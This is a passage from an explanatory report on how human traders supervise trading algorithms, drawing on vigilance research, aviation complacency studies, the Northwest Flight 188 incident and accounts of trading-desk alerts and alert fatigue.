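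*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the same tendency in people who searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

The rarity of signals may also explain why watchers grow more cautious over time. Volunteers usually begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea. Expectations also persist. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised with rare ones, even when both groups faced the same rate.

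Faults on a trading desk are probably much rarer than the tools in these pictures. The trader from the previous section, who looks at twelve windows once a minute, takes 5,760 looks in an eight-hour day. If one serious fault appears every 20 working days, about one look in 115,000 coincides with its start. Experimenters cannot easily test such odds, because a volunteer would have to watch for a month to see one signal. Extrapolating from 1 per cent suggests a high miss rate, but a trader can look again a minute later, whereas the pictures in the search experiment disappeared once the searcher had answered.

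### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work Seyfert drew on, applied the vigilance findings to automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators must then watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and she thought people badly suited to both tasks.

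Lisanne Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, gives the half-hour limit as a reason for caution before relying on a driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

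She also found that an operator cannot check each of a computer's decisions as it is made, because firms install computers to weigh more information, faster, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A trader who supervises algorithms is in much the same situation, though he can notice when an algorithm holds more shares than it should.

Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has been writing code all morning and suddenly has to decide whether to sell 40,000 shares has not had that time to prepare.

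Bainbridge was writing about industrial control, and her half-hour limit is stronger than Mackworth's results justify. His volunteers still detected signals after half an hour, but fewer of them. It would be fairer to say that people monitor for rare faults unreliably than that they cannot do it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) accepts her point that advanced systems make operators more important, and adds that the variability engineers try to remove from human work is an asset, because few engineering solutions would work without it.

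### Boredom in supervisory control

Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, has run experiments that resemble algorithm supervision more closely than Mackworth's clock does. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had volunteers supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software planned most of the vehicles' work and needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

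The volunteers spent almost half the session distracted. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second best was distracted for almost a third of the session and scored only 1 per cent lower. He returned to the display periodically, paying just enough attention to help the software when necessary. His approach resembles that of the high-frequency traders who chatted to researchers and hurried back to their desks when a phone buzzed.

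Periodic checking suits work in which most problems can wait a few minutes. It is riskier for a market maker, who can start losing money as soon as a price feed freezes. The experiment also used a simulation, in which neglect cost nobody any money, so supervisors with their bonuses at stake might have spent less time distracted.

Some evidence comes from professionals. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity of Italian air traffic controllers during 45-minute simulations based on real traffic at Munich airport. In one simulation, the software did nearly everything while the controllers supervised. The researchers had already identified brain signals that accompanied falling vigilance in 13 students who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. They found much the same signals in the controllers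 and used them to classify changes in vigilance with up to 84 per cent accuracy.

This suggests that experienced professionals lose focus much as students do, even in a realistic setting. But a brain signal is a less direct measure of vigilance than a missed fault. Sebastiani and colleagues also list the stock market among the highly automated fields in which others have observed reduced vigilance, but only in passing, and they collected no data from traders.

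Satellite operators may be the closest match to supervisors who only watch. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) describes people who work shifts in windowless rooms and often spend a whole shift on only routine checks and data uploads. The review links boredom to errors of omission, in which an operator fails to do something he should have done. Most of its evidence comes from aviation, however, and it calls for more research on satellite operators because little exists.

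### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

Peter Hancock, a human-factors psychologist, has argued that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. On his account, experimenters make people watch something they have no reason to care about and then measure how they lose interest. People who chose to watch for their own reasons might not show the same decline.

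Laboratory tasks have become less like real monitoring work. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends one in which volunteers view a stream of images that each last 800 milliseconds and respond when one lasts 1,120. Their performance falls within about three minutes, so researchers can produce the decline several times in a session. Skinner and Giesbrecht want to adapt the task so that it also yields enough false alarms to calculate d′ and c. But a decline that appears in three minutes may not have the same cause as one that appears after an hour of watching radar.

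Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur outside the laboratory. Drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic and dangerous situations, and researchers have seen comparable declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Mackworth began with a problem that aircrew already had. These cases show that attention fails in jobs that matter, which answers the strongest version of Hancock's argument.

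The laboratory curve may not apply to every job. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people examining mammograms for signs of cancer, whose sensitivity did not decline over time. They suggest the high stakes may be the reason. The smooth curve, with its steep early fall, is an average over many volunteers, and few individuals follow it closely. A firm therefore could not use it to predict that a particular supervisor will be unreliable after 30 minutes.

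### What differs at a trading desk

Traders have money at stake, which should make them try harder than a paid volunteer does, but the evidence that this lasts is weak. In the experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues review, rewards improved performance only briefly. High stakes also did not stop the wartime aircrew from missing submarines, which went on to attack Allied ships. Feedback on performance has a better record, but supervisors get little feedback on their own watching. The profit figures they see all day measure how the algorithm is doing, and do not show a supervisor the fault he missed that happened to lose no money.

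Constant movement on the screen probably helps a supervisor stay awake, but it makes faults harder to find. People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, and fewer still when the events come at irregular intervals, because there is never a safe moment to rest. Market prices change quickly and irregularly. Parasuraman's rule was that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from harmless events, was most at risk when events came at least every 2.5 seconds and the watcher had to remember what normal looked like. A supervisor faces that combination if he has to notice that an algorithm is trading faster than it did an hour ago. If the screen instead shows the algorithm's price beside the market price, he can compare the two without relying on memory.

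Experiments with several displays have given mixed results. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance began to decline from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. A supervisor with many windows open might therefore be as unreliable at ten in the morning as at four in the afternoon.

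In one early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in both detection and speed of response. Phone calls and questions from colleagues may therefore help a supervisor stay attentive, but an hour of coding is too long to be the same kind of interruption.

The most helpful difference is that many trading faults stay visible. When Mackworth's pointer skipped a step, it left no trace, but a position that is too large stays on the screen and usually keeps growing. Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline over a watch if the signals persist. That should make firms less worried that supervisors will miss faults altogether, but supervisors may still notice them late. If a faulty algorithm loses £1,000 a minute, noticing after ten minutes instead of one costs the firm an extra £9,000.

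## Do traders come to rely on automation too much, as pilots can?

A supervisor may also be slow to notice a fault because she trusts the algorithm and is busy with something else. Psychologists call this automation complacency and have studied it mainly in flight simulators. The interviews and fieldwork with traders did not measure it, so how well the simulator findings apply to algorithm supervisors depends on how closely their work resembles a pilot's.

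### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They performed a manual tracking task, which needs constant small corrections, and managed the aircraft's fuel. Software watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed.

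The researchers varied the software's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some participants it stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting the software's failures than those in the switching group. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made participants complacent.

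People in the simulator detected failures very efficiently when watching the systems was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. Problems appeared when they also had to fly the aircraft. This is the most useful result for separating complacency from the vigilance decrement, because Mackworth's volunteers got worse with little to do but watch a clock.

If the same holds on a trading desk, the trader most at risk of complacency is one who writes a program while supervising a steady algorithm. A night trader who only watches would be less prone to it, though he would still have to cope with boredom and sleepiness. The people who only watched performed well, but their sessions lasted half an hour, so the result may not apply to a much longer night shift.

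### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks focus on the manual ones and give less attention to the one the software seems to be doing well. They report that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

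They link complacency to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice instead of checking for oneself. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two slightly differently, treating missing advice as a test of complacency and wrong advice as a test of automation bias. They study what people do at the first failure after a long run of correct advice.

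Both errors are easy to imagine at a trading desk. Suppose a dashboard shows a green light beside each price feed. If a feed freezes and the light stays green, a supervisor who doesn't look at the prices makes an error of omission. If the dashboard wrongly reports that the firm is short of 40,000 shares and recommends buying them, she makes an error of commission if she buys without checking. In either case, she could have spotted the fault elsewhere on her screens. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that the two problems overlap and both depend on attention.

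They also report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. EU and British rules require both the trader and independent risk staff to monitor an algorithm. This safeguard is probably weaker if both rely on the same status indicator, although that is an inference from research on other occupations.

### Out of the loop

Once supervisors catch a fault, they have to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied what happens then to people who work "out of the loop", leaving the decisions to a machine and following its progress. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice as a specialist would, and then made the program fail.

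People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. How much of it people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people shifted from active to passive processing, following the machine's decisions without working through the problem themselves.

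A supervisor could therefore check her screens as often as she should and still be slow when she has to act. She may have seen every change in a position without asking why the algorithm was building it. If the algorithm then fails, she has to work out its reasons while the price moves against her. One proposed remedy is to leave people some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic as a way to keep operators involved.

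Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, offer a different explanation for why people perform poorly when they have little to do. In their theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks to match a light workload, leaving less to draw on when the machine fails. The theory would fit a quiet trading desk, but it fits poorly with the 1993 experiments, in which people with the lightest workload detected failures best. Those people only had to notice a failure, though, and reduced capacity might matter more for someone who has to sort out a large unwanted position in a falling market.

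### What airline pilots think about

For *Thoughts in flight* (2014), Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist with an airline pilot's certificate, and Jonathan Schooler, who studies mind-wandering, had 18 working Boeing 747 pilots fly an arrival into New York in a full simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot whether he was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

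The pilots chose between two levels of automation. With the higher level, they thought less about the immediate task (27 per cent of answers, against 50 per cent with the lower level) and more about the rest of the flight (56 per cent against 29), as automation's promoters had hoped. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common, at 18 per cent with the higher level and 21 per cent with the lower.

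Pilots had more unrelated thoughts when things were going well. When they were on course to meet the altitude and speed they had been given, 21 per cent of their answers concerned unrelated thoughts, against 7 per cent when they were about to miss. When neither pilot was operating the automation's controls, the figure was 25 per cent, against 2 per cent when one of them was. The low percentages are imprecise because they represent only 2 answers out of 28 and 1 out of 43, but the differences are large. Casner and Schooler suspect that unrelated thoughts are more common on real long-haul flights, which are longer and less demanding, and where nobody is assessing the pilot.

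The 2014 study did not show that wandering thoughts made pilots fly worse. In *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), 16 pilots averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours acted as the "pilot monitoring", who watches while a colleague flies. They had to call out assigned altitudes as the aircraft climbed or descended. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (about 25 per cent), and only one pilot made every call.

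The pilots' performance did not decline over the watch, though each flight segment averaged only 16.5 minutes. It suffered much more from other tasks, such as talking to air traffic control. Pilots made 82 per cent of callouts when they were free and 42 per cent when they were busy. This resembles the 1993 result, since monitoring got worse when people had other tasks to do at the same time.

Pilots who had no other task often let their thoughts drift, and 36 per cent of all answers concerned something unrelated to the flight. On the approach to the airport, when there were gaps between callouts, pilots tended to daydream during the gaps and did not miss callouts as a result. During the earlier arrival phase, the callouts came without gaps, but pilots' minds still wandered and they missed some callouts.

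### Northwest Airlines Flight 188

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. The pilots had been out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes in unusual detail how the two experienced pilots stopped monitoring the flight.

At 6.57 p.m. the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change radio frequency. This required turning a dial and then pressing a button, and the investigators think he probably began to dial the new frequency but never finished. The captain was probably in the lavatory at about that time, and so would not have noticed. After he returned, the two pilots began discussing a confusing new system for choosing their work schedules, and both opened their laptops. This was against company policy, according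 to the NTSB (quoted in FlightGlobal, 2010).

From about 7.32 the airline's dispatchers sent a series of text messages, which made an indicator blink but produced no sound. As the aircraft neared Minneapolis, its displays also showed at least nine messages about its position. The pilots noticed none of these messages. At about 8.01 the autopilot stopped following the programmed route and held a heading. Eventually a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. The captain looked down and found no flight plan on his display, and the crew told a controller, "we got distracted and we've overflown Minneapolis". The captain later estimated that the conversation about schedules had lasted around 15 minutes.

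The aircraft landed safely. Both pilots said they had not fallen asleep. The NTSB gave the probable cause as their failure to monitor the radio, instruments and progress of the flight after conversation and activities unrelated to flying distracted them.

The investigators described the air traffic controllers, not the pilots, as "complacent". Controllers told them that airliners lost contact up to several times a shift, usually briefly. The NTSB thought this experience had probably made controllers slow to tell their managers about Flight 188, although under the rules they should have considered an aircraft possibly suspicious after five minutes of silence. Two of the controllers also handed over to colleagues without mentioning that the flight had not checked in. Trading desks that work in shifts could lose information in the same way.

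Unlike in the simulator experiments, the automation on Flight 188 did its job. It flew the aircraft steadily while the pilots attended to something else, much as the algorithms in the previous sections run while their supervisors write code. Flight 188 is also a single case, and nobody would have investigated flights on which pilots talked about their schedules and then landed on time, so it cannot show how often such lapses lead to trouble.

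### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Calling people complacent blames them, perhaps unfairly. If a system almost never fails, it is sensible to check it less often and spend the time on something more useful. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler consider whether pilots' minds wander as a rational response to systems that do so much, so reliably, while procedures offer little guidance on how to monitor them. Pilots using such systems may wonder what else there is to think about.

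A person is complacent only if she checks less often than the system's reliability warrants, so the accusation needs a standard. A simple calculation provides one. Suppose an algorithm develops a fault at random, on average once every M minutes. The fault costs L pounds a minute until the supervisor notices it, and each check costs c pounds of her time. If she checks every T minutes, a fault will on average have been running for half of that interval when she finds it. Her average cost per minute is then:

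cost = c ÷ T + (L × T) ÷ (2 × M)

The first part is the cost of checking, and it falls as she checks less often. The second is the cost of faults, which rises. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2 × c × M ÷ L)

Suppose a fault occurs once every 20 eight-hour days, or 9,600 minutes, and costs £1,000 a minute until a supervisor finds it. Each check takes 30 seconds of her time, which costs 50p at £60 an hour. Checking every √9.6 minutes, or about 3.1, minimises the combined cost of checks and faults. A supervisor who does this may still find a fault that has already cost £3,000, through bad luck rather than complacency. One who checks every half-hour saves about £70 a day in checking time but costs the firm roughly £670 a day more in faults, on average.

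If faults became a hundred times rarer, the best interval would be ten times longer, about 31 minutes, and the trader who checks every half hour would be checking often enough. Checking a more reliable algorithm less often is therefore rational, but the interval should grow only with the square root of the average time between faults.

The formula assumes that a person notices the fault every time they look. If they notice it only 70 per cent of the time, the best interval between looks drops to about 2.3 minutes, so someone whose attention is unreliable should look more often.

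In practice a supervisor doesn't know how often faults occur, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than she might think. If faults came at random, once every 60 working days on average, she would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 60 days. After three months without a fault, she may conclude that the algorithm is safer than it is.

Her interests may also differ from the firm's. If she bears a tenth of any loss, through her bonus, but all the tedium of checking, the best interval between checks for her is nearly ten minutes instead of three. The firm might call her complacent, but the cause would be the way it pays her.

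This reasoning weakens some claims about complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures, but a person can miss failures while checking at a sensible rate, particularly if she has other important work. Still, some people in the constant-reliability condition had software that was consistently poor, which gave them little reason to check it less. The objection also does little to explain why the pilots in *Vigilance impossible* missed a quarter of the callouts they knew they had to make, even with an experimenter sitting behind them.

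### Pilots and algorithm supervisors compared

Traders are probably less prone than pilots to rely too much on automation, because the systems they deal with fail more often. The only evidence for this difference is one hedge fund manager's remark to Beunza and colleagues about frequent failures at outside counterparties. People in the 1993 experiments caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests that traders who often deal with broken connections stay warier than pilots whose systems rarely fail. But a trader who has learned to distrust an exchange's data feed may still trust his own code.

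Fieldworkers saw supervisors writing code, which is direct evidence that supervision competes with other tasks. It seems fairly safe to infer that supervisors miss faults as a result, given how badly busy pilots did at their callouts, but none of the fieldworkers compared what appeared on the screens with what the traders noticed. Supervisors who only watch are more like the people in the 1993 study who had no other task.

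Harm often comes faster in trading. Flight 188 flew on for over an hour without hurting anyone, whereas a market maker with a frozen price feed can lose money at once. Some cockpit lapses also cause harm quickly, however. Casner and Schooler recall the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in 1972, who were so occupied with a burned-out indicator bulb that they didn't notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades.

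If the fault in the example cost £1 million a minute, the best interval between checks under the checking formula would be about six seconds, but each check takes 30 seconds. Even a conscientious supervisor could not check that often, so the firm would have to rely on automatic limits. This result is arithmetic rather than evidence about real desks.

The contrast between constant adjusters and "anti-traders" in Beunza and colleagues' interviews suggests that how often traders intervene varies from firm to firm. Pilots' minds wandered far less when they had their hands on the controls, and Endsley and Kiris found that keeping some control protected people's awareness. These findings suggest that the "anti-traders" are at greater risk. But adjusting an algorithm doesn't necessarily involve checking it, and a trader absorbed in its settings might overlook a fault in the price feed.

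The supervisors Seyfert met had their profit and loss on screen, whereas pilots have no single number that shows how well a flight is going. A sudden loss should quickly bring a supervisor's attention back, but a faulty algorithm that keeps buying will make money as long as the price rises. Profits may even make supervisors less attentive, if their minds wander when things go well, as the pilots' did. Both effects on attention are inferences, since no study described here compared supervisors' attention on winning and losing days.

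Traders who lose track of what an algorithm is doing can also halt it before working out the reason, whereas a pilot who is confused at 37,000 feet has to keep flying. The traders whom Borch and colleagues followed withdrew their offers several times a day. Being able to stop should reduce the harm from being out of the loop, though this is an inference. The firm still keeps whatever the algorithm has already bought, and a supervisor has to notice the fault before deciding to stop.

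Pilots have an advantage over traders in licensing and training, but perhaps a smaller one than one would expect. Airline pilots train in simulators and hold certificates that a regulator can revoke, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with both pilots of Flight 188. The interviews and fieldwork with traders do not establish how often firms rehearse failures with the traders who supervise algorithms, so any gap in training is partly an inference. Evidence from aviation suggests that more practice would not make these supervisors check more reliably, since experts become complacent too. Practice might help more once a supervisor has noticed a fault and has to decide how to respond, for example what to do with 40,000 unwanted shares.

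## How do alerts reach traders, and how do they cope with many at once?

Traders who write code during quiet periods rely on alerts to notice when their algorithms go wrong. Trading firms use colours, pop-ups, emails, text messages and sounds. Fieldworkers have described the sounds in some detail, but the main accounts of what happens when many alerts arrive together come from people who design or sell alerting software.

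### Colours, messages and phone calls

*How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, reports interviews with nine firms that use algorithms to trade their own money. When trading breaches a risk limit, a firm's platform may play a sound or send the trader a text message or email. At some firms, risk staff also get the alert. Some platforms also warn the firm when an order approaches its limit. None of the firms described receiving alerts by chat.

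Alert channels differ in how hard they are to ignore. An email stays unseen until somebody opens it, and in 2012 staff at Knight Capital did not act on emails about its faulty software. A pop-up appears in front of whatever the trader is doing, but he can click it away, as the Citigroup trader did in 2022. A log is the easiest to miss, because nothing draws attention to a new line. The traders Seyfert met had logs of their network connections among the windows on their screens.

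Brandon DeCoster, a product manager at the trading-technology vendor FIXFlyer, makes the same distinction. He says monitoring gives information to a person who looks for it, while an alert interrupts a person who is doing something else.

Traders often set each row of their blotter, the list of their orders and positions, to turn red if a share falls by more than a chosen amount. In Markets Media's *Keeping the Trader in Machine Learning* (2016), Henri Waelbroeck, research director at the software vendor Portware, pointed out that half the blotter turns red when the whole market drops. If the threshold is 2 per cent and the market falls by 3 per cent, most rows turn red, and the trader can't tell from the colour which share is falling because his own algorithm keeps selling it. That row would stand out if the software compared each share with the market instead.

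Waelbroeck, speaking about traders in general, wanted alerts that would estimate what was likely to happen next and list the trader's options. He described this as an early area of research, and his company had an interest in selling the result.

The fieldwork showed that traders who have left their desks receive alerts on their phones. Staff also use phones to find out what an alert means. At some of the firms Clark and Ranjan describe, the platform pauses or shuts down when orders fill suspiciously fast, and staff then call the exchange or the firm that clears their trades to check what has happened.

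### Doorbells, steam engines and a siren

Electronic traders were using sound before most of them supervised algorithms. Seyfert describes software such as MarketSounds and VirtualPit, which played the shuffling and shouting of a crowd to former floor traders who missed the noise. The sounds gave them atmosphere but little information.

The sounds he heard in algorithmic trading firms had a more practical purpose. When he entered one trading room, he heard the loud sounds of steamboats, bull horns and car horns. A doorbell might signal a small trade and a steam engine a large one, while a siren meant that the system had sent an order and immediately cancelled it. Most of the sounds come from widely available software, but each company assigns its own meanings to them, so a trader who changes firms presumably has to learn a new code.

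One head of trading told Seyfert that his firm's alerts had previously been mostly animal noises. The firm switched to industrial sounds after traders complained that they felt as if they were in a zoo. This is a rare recorded case of traders getting their alerts changed. They seem to have objected to the kind of noise rather than the amount, since the firm replaced the sounds instead of turning them off.

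A typical system runs hundreds of algorithms with different strategies, and the trader learns which ones are active from both sounds and on-screen information. Error warnings come through the same loudspeakers, so they have to stand out from the routine sounds. A siren that sounds for a cancelled order may make that harder, because high-frequency algorithms cancel orders all the time and a trader can hardly treat each siren as an emergency.

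Sounds also interrupt traders' usual round of the windows, sometimes drawing their eyes back to a screen they have just passed. For the trader with twelve windows, a sound could cut the longest delay in seeing a fault from 55 seconds to a second or two, if someone had assigned a sound to that kind of fault.

Sound can quickly draw a practised listener's attention, even during a conversation. Seyfert interviewed a head of trading who sat in an office next to the desk, had no trading screens and followed the firm's activity mainly by listening to it. During one interview, an algorithm sold about 1,500 lots, the standard units in which a market trades, and the system played the sound for it. He jumped up, left the office and checked the trade with the person at the screen. Seyfert does not report whether anything was wrong with the sale, so the episode doesn't show that sound helps managers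 catch faults.

The lack of noise surprised Borch and colleagues when they entered a high-frequency trading room. In some firms, the main interruption was the chime of an old-fashioned cash register, which software played whenever an algorithm made a solid profit.

Supervisors would probably notice different things in the two kinds of room. If an algorithm repeatedly bought the same share by mistake, a supervisor in Seyfert's noisy room would hear a run of doorbells or steam engines. In the quiet room, she would hear nothing unless the price happened to rise, when a cash register sound would signal a profit. Because that sound marks only profits, it would not alert her to a loss.

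Neither study shows which kind of room is more common, though Seyfert writes that many automated traders work with sound.

### What silence can mean

An ordinary alarm sounds only when something is wrong, whereas the doorbell and steam engine sounds signal normal business. People at the desk get used to the pace of these sounds and can notice when it changes, as the head of trading did when he judged by ear that the market was slow.

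This could help with faults where something fails to happen. If an algorithm loses its connection and stops trading, there may be no event to trigger an alarm, but the doorbells stop. A broken alarm is silent, just like a working one when nothing is wrong, which is why Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed. But if a system that normally rings every few seconds breaks down, people can hear that it has stopped.

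How much a silence means depends on the usual pace. Suppose the doorbell rings every ten seconds on average, and trades arrive independently and at random. Then:

chance of a silent minute = e^(−60 ÷ 10) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%

That is about one minute in 400, so a supervisor who hears nothing for a minute has good reason to look up. If the average is only one trade a minute, the chance is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, and she can infer almost nothing from a silent minute. Real trades tend to come in bursts, which makes long silences more common than the formula gives. A supervisor who has just come on shift does not yet know the normal pace, and on a slow night she may not hear enough trades to learn it.

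An alarm also has the great advantage of interrupting people. A supervisor has to be listening at least a little to notice that a sound has stopped, and she may not be if she is absorbed in her code. Neither Seyfert nor Borch and colleagues tested whether traders who work with sound find faults sooner than those who don't. Seyfert was more interested in how sound binds traders to their machines.

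### Too many alerts at once

DeCoster gives the clearest account of how a desk ends up with more alerts than anyone can read, in an undated article. His company sells trading technology and the article contains no data, but he describes specific failures that a researcher could look for.

Many floods of alerts begin with a single fault. If an exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, stops working, thousands of orders go stale and each one can trigger its own alert. DeCoster imagines ten thousand rejected orders in a minute, all caused by the same problem. A trader who spent one second on each message would need nearly three hours to read them all.

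DeCoster recommends sending one critical alert in place of the ten thousand. He also recommends limiting how often an alert can repeat, and masking, in which the software hides minor alerts while a more serious one is active. The firm has to build these filters in advance, so a trader can't improvise them during a flood of alerts. Masking may also hide a second, unrelated fault that starts while the first is active.

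Some systems raise the same warnings every day when the market opens, because volume jumps, and again after it closes, because connections shut down. DeCoster writes that operations teams all over the world clear these meaningless alerts in bulk as a daily ritual, and he thinks this trains them to ignore the system. They could easily clear a warning of a real fault at the opening along with the rest. But he is writing about support staff, and traders may behave differently.

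It sometimes makes sense to pass alerts to support staff. DeCoster gives the example of a warning that a child order may have lost its link to its parent. Somebody must search the order database to check, and a supervisor with a live position has no time for that. If an exchange has not acknowledged an order, trade support can likewise sort that out with a phone call. Handing over an alert causes delay, though, and somebody still has to decide what to do with the position in the meantime.

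The evidence on raising alert thresholds is about who is allowed to do it. Seyfert found that traders might change some limits, such as order size, if they saw a chance of profit, but might not be allowed to override certain protections, some of which exchanges also monitor. One firm in Clark and Ranjan's study gave its trading staff no access to risk controls. Another gave its most profitable traders higher limits, so they would get fewer alerts for the same size of position. None of these accounts describes a trader raising a limit just to stop its alerts, though this has probably happened.

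Muting is the least documented way of coping with many alerts. The traders in Borch and colleagues' study left their phone alerts on even during interviews, and Seyfert does not describe anyone turning the sound off. No study appears to record how often traders mute, filter or bulk-clear their alerts, or what they miss when they do.

Some firms avoid the problem by having the software act first. The platforms Clark and Ranjan describe can stop trading, sell off positions or require the trader to take an opposite position. In one case, an algorithm failed to log the confirmations of its sell orders and kept sending more. The firm's risk platform detected this within seconds and shut down trading. After another firm was caught up in someone else's runaway algorithm, it introduced delays of five to ten seconds whenever its own orders filled too quickly. The delay gives a supervisor a little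 time to look before losses grow.

### Traders who don't use alerts

*Front Office Alerts Redesign*, a page from a designer's portfolio, describes traders who had hardly any alerts on Fidessa, a trading platform owned by ION Group. Only 13 per cent of users actively used the alerts, and 79 per cent did not because the available triggers were too limited. An alert could go off when an order changed state, for example, but not when it was filling too slowly. Alert settings were also scattered across several tools, and many users did not know what the platform could already do.

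The interviewees included "low-touch" traders, who handle large numbers of orders through execution algorithms and so come close to supervising algorithms. They wanted to hear about market movements and to apply an alert to many orders at once, as setting up alerts one order at a time was no use to them.

The designer gives no sample size and reports the increase in alerts created after the redesign as 25-fold in one place and 34-fold in another. Both figures exceed the head of product's target of 20-fold. But traders who create that many more alerts may also receive far more that need no action, and the designer doesn't report how many were useful.

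The Fidessa alerts were optional, but a supervisor cannot normally decline the warnings from her firm's risk system. She could easily get too many risk warnings and too few of the alerts she would choose. Designers of alert systems have little research on traders to work from, and *The Tradewell Playbook*, a student-style exercise in designing one for traders, took its ideas from six other high-stakes occupations.

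### A survey of tired traders

In *Fatigue and burnout*, a survey published in March 2026 by the research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 51 per cent of American equity traders named internal technology problems as their biggest source of fatigue and burnout. Regulatory and compliance demands came next at 27 per cent, followed by career uncertainty at 25 and work-life balance at 20. Another 11 per cent said that nothing caused them stress. The survey may not supply the missing evidence on alert fatigue, because none of these answers refers specifically to alerts.

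The traders worked on the buy side, for investors such as fund managers. The company interviewed 86 of them in September and October 2025, so 51 per cent is about 44 people. Even if the 86 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be between about 40 and 62 per cent. The five percentages add up to 134, so some traders presumably gave more than one answer. The 51 per cent may therefore be the share who named technology at all, rather than the share who put it first.

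Traders in the survey described how worn out they felt and what they blamed for it. Although the survey uses the word "fatigue", it does not measure alert fatigue, which would require recording the alerts and what traders did about them. In its press release, Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) lists the traders' complaints as login delays, data that differ between platforms, slow analytics and unreliable execution tools, all of which a trader could face without receiving any unnecessary alerts.

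The respondents were also equity traders in general, and the published summary does not separate out those who mainly supervise algorithms. For that group, the survey's more useful finding may be about trust. Jesse Forster, who wrote the report, says traders have to verify their systems instead of relying on them, by double-checking data feeds and settings and remembering workarounds. This behavior, the opposite of automation complacency, may protect a desk against some faults, but it uses up attention that traders need for other things.

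### Alerts in trade surveillance

The phrase "alert fatigue" is easiest to find among compliance analysts who look for market abuse. Their job is slower than that of traders who supervise algorithms, so their experience is weak evidence about those traders.

*Survey Sees Compliance “Alert Fatigue”* (Lambert, 2025) summarises a report by Eventus, which sells surveillance software, and the research firm Datos Insights. More than 70 per cent of respondents from 20 banks and broker-dealers reported false-positive rates above 25 per cent. A firm where 30 per cent of alerts are false would be counted together with one where 95 per cent are, though their problems are very different. Eventus sponsored the report and benefits if compliance departments conclude that they need better software.

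Eventus and Datos Insights argue that false alerts add to analysts' manual work and make them more likely to overlook real abuse. The extra work follows almost by definition, since somebody has to look at each alert. It is plausible that analysts also miss more abuse, but Lambert's summary doesn't include a count of missed cases. According to the report, part of the problem is that wrong timestamps and incomplete records make it harder to detect suspicious trading accurately.

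Surveillance teams, like trading desks, cope partly by adjusting thresholds and letting software close alerts automatically. But unlike a trader who clicks away a pop-up, they must be able to justify each method to a regulator. They should therefore have better records of dismissed alerts than trading desks do, which would make alert fatigue easier to study in surveillance teams.

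## When do false alarms make people stop responding?

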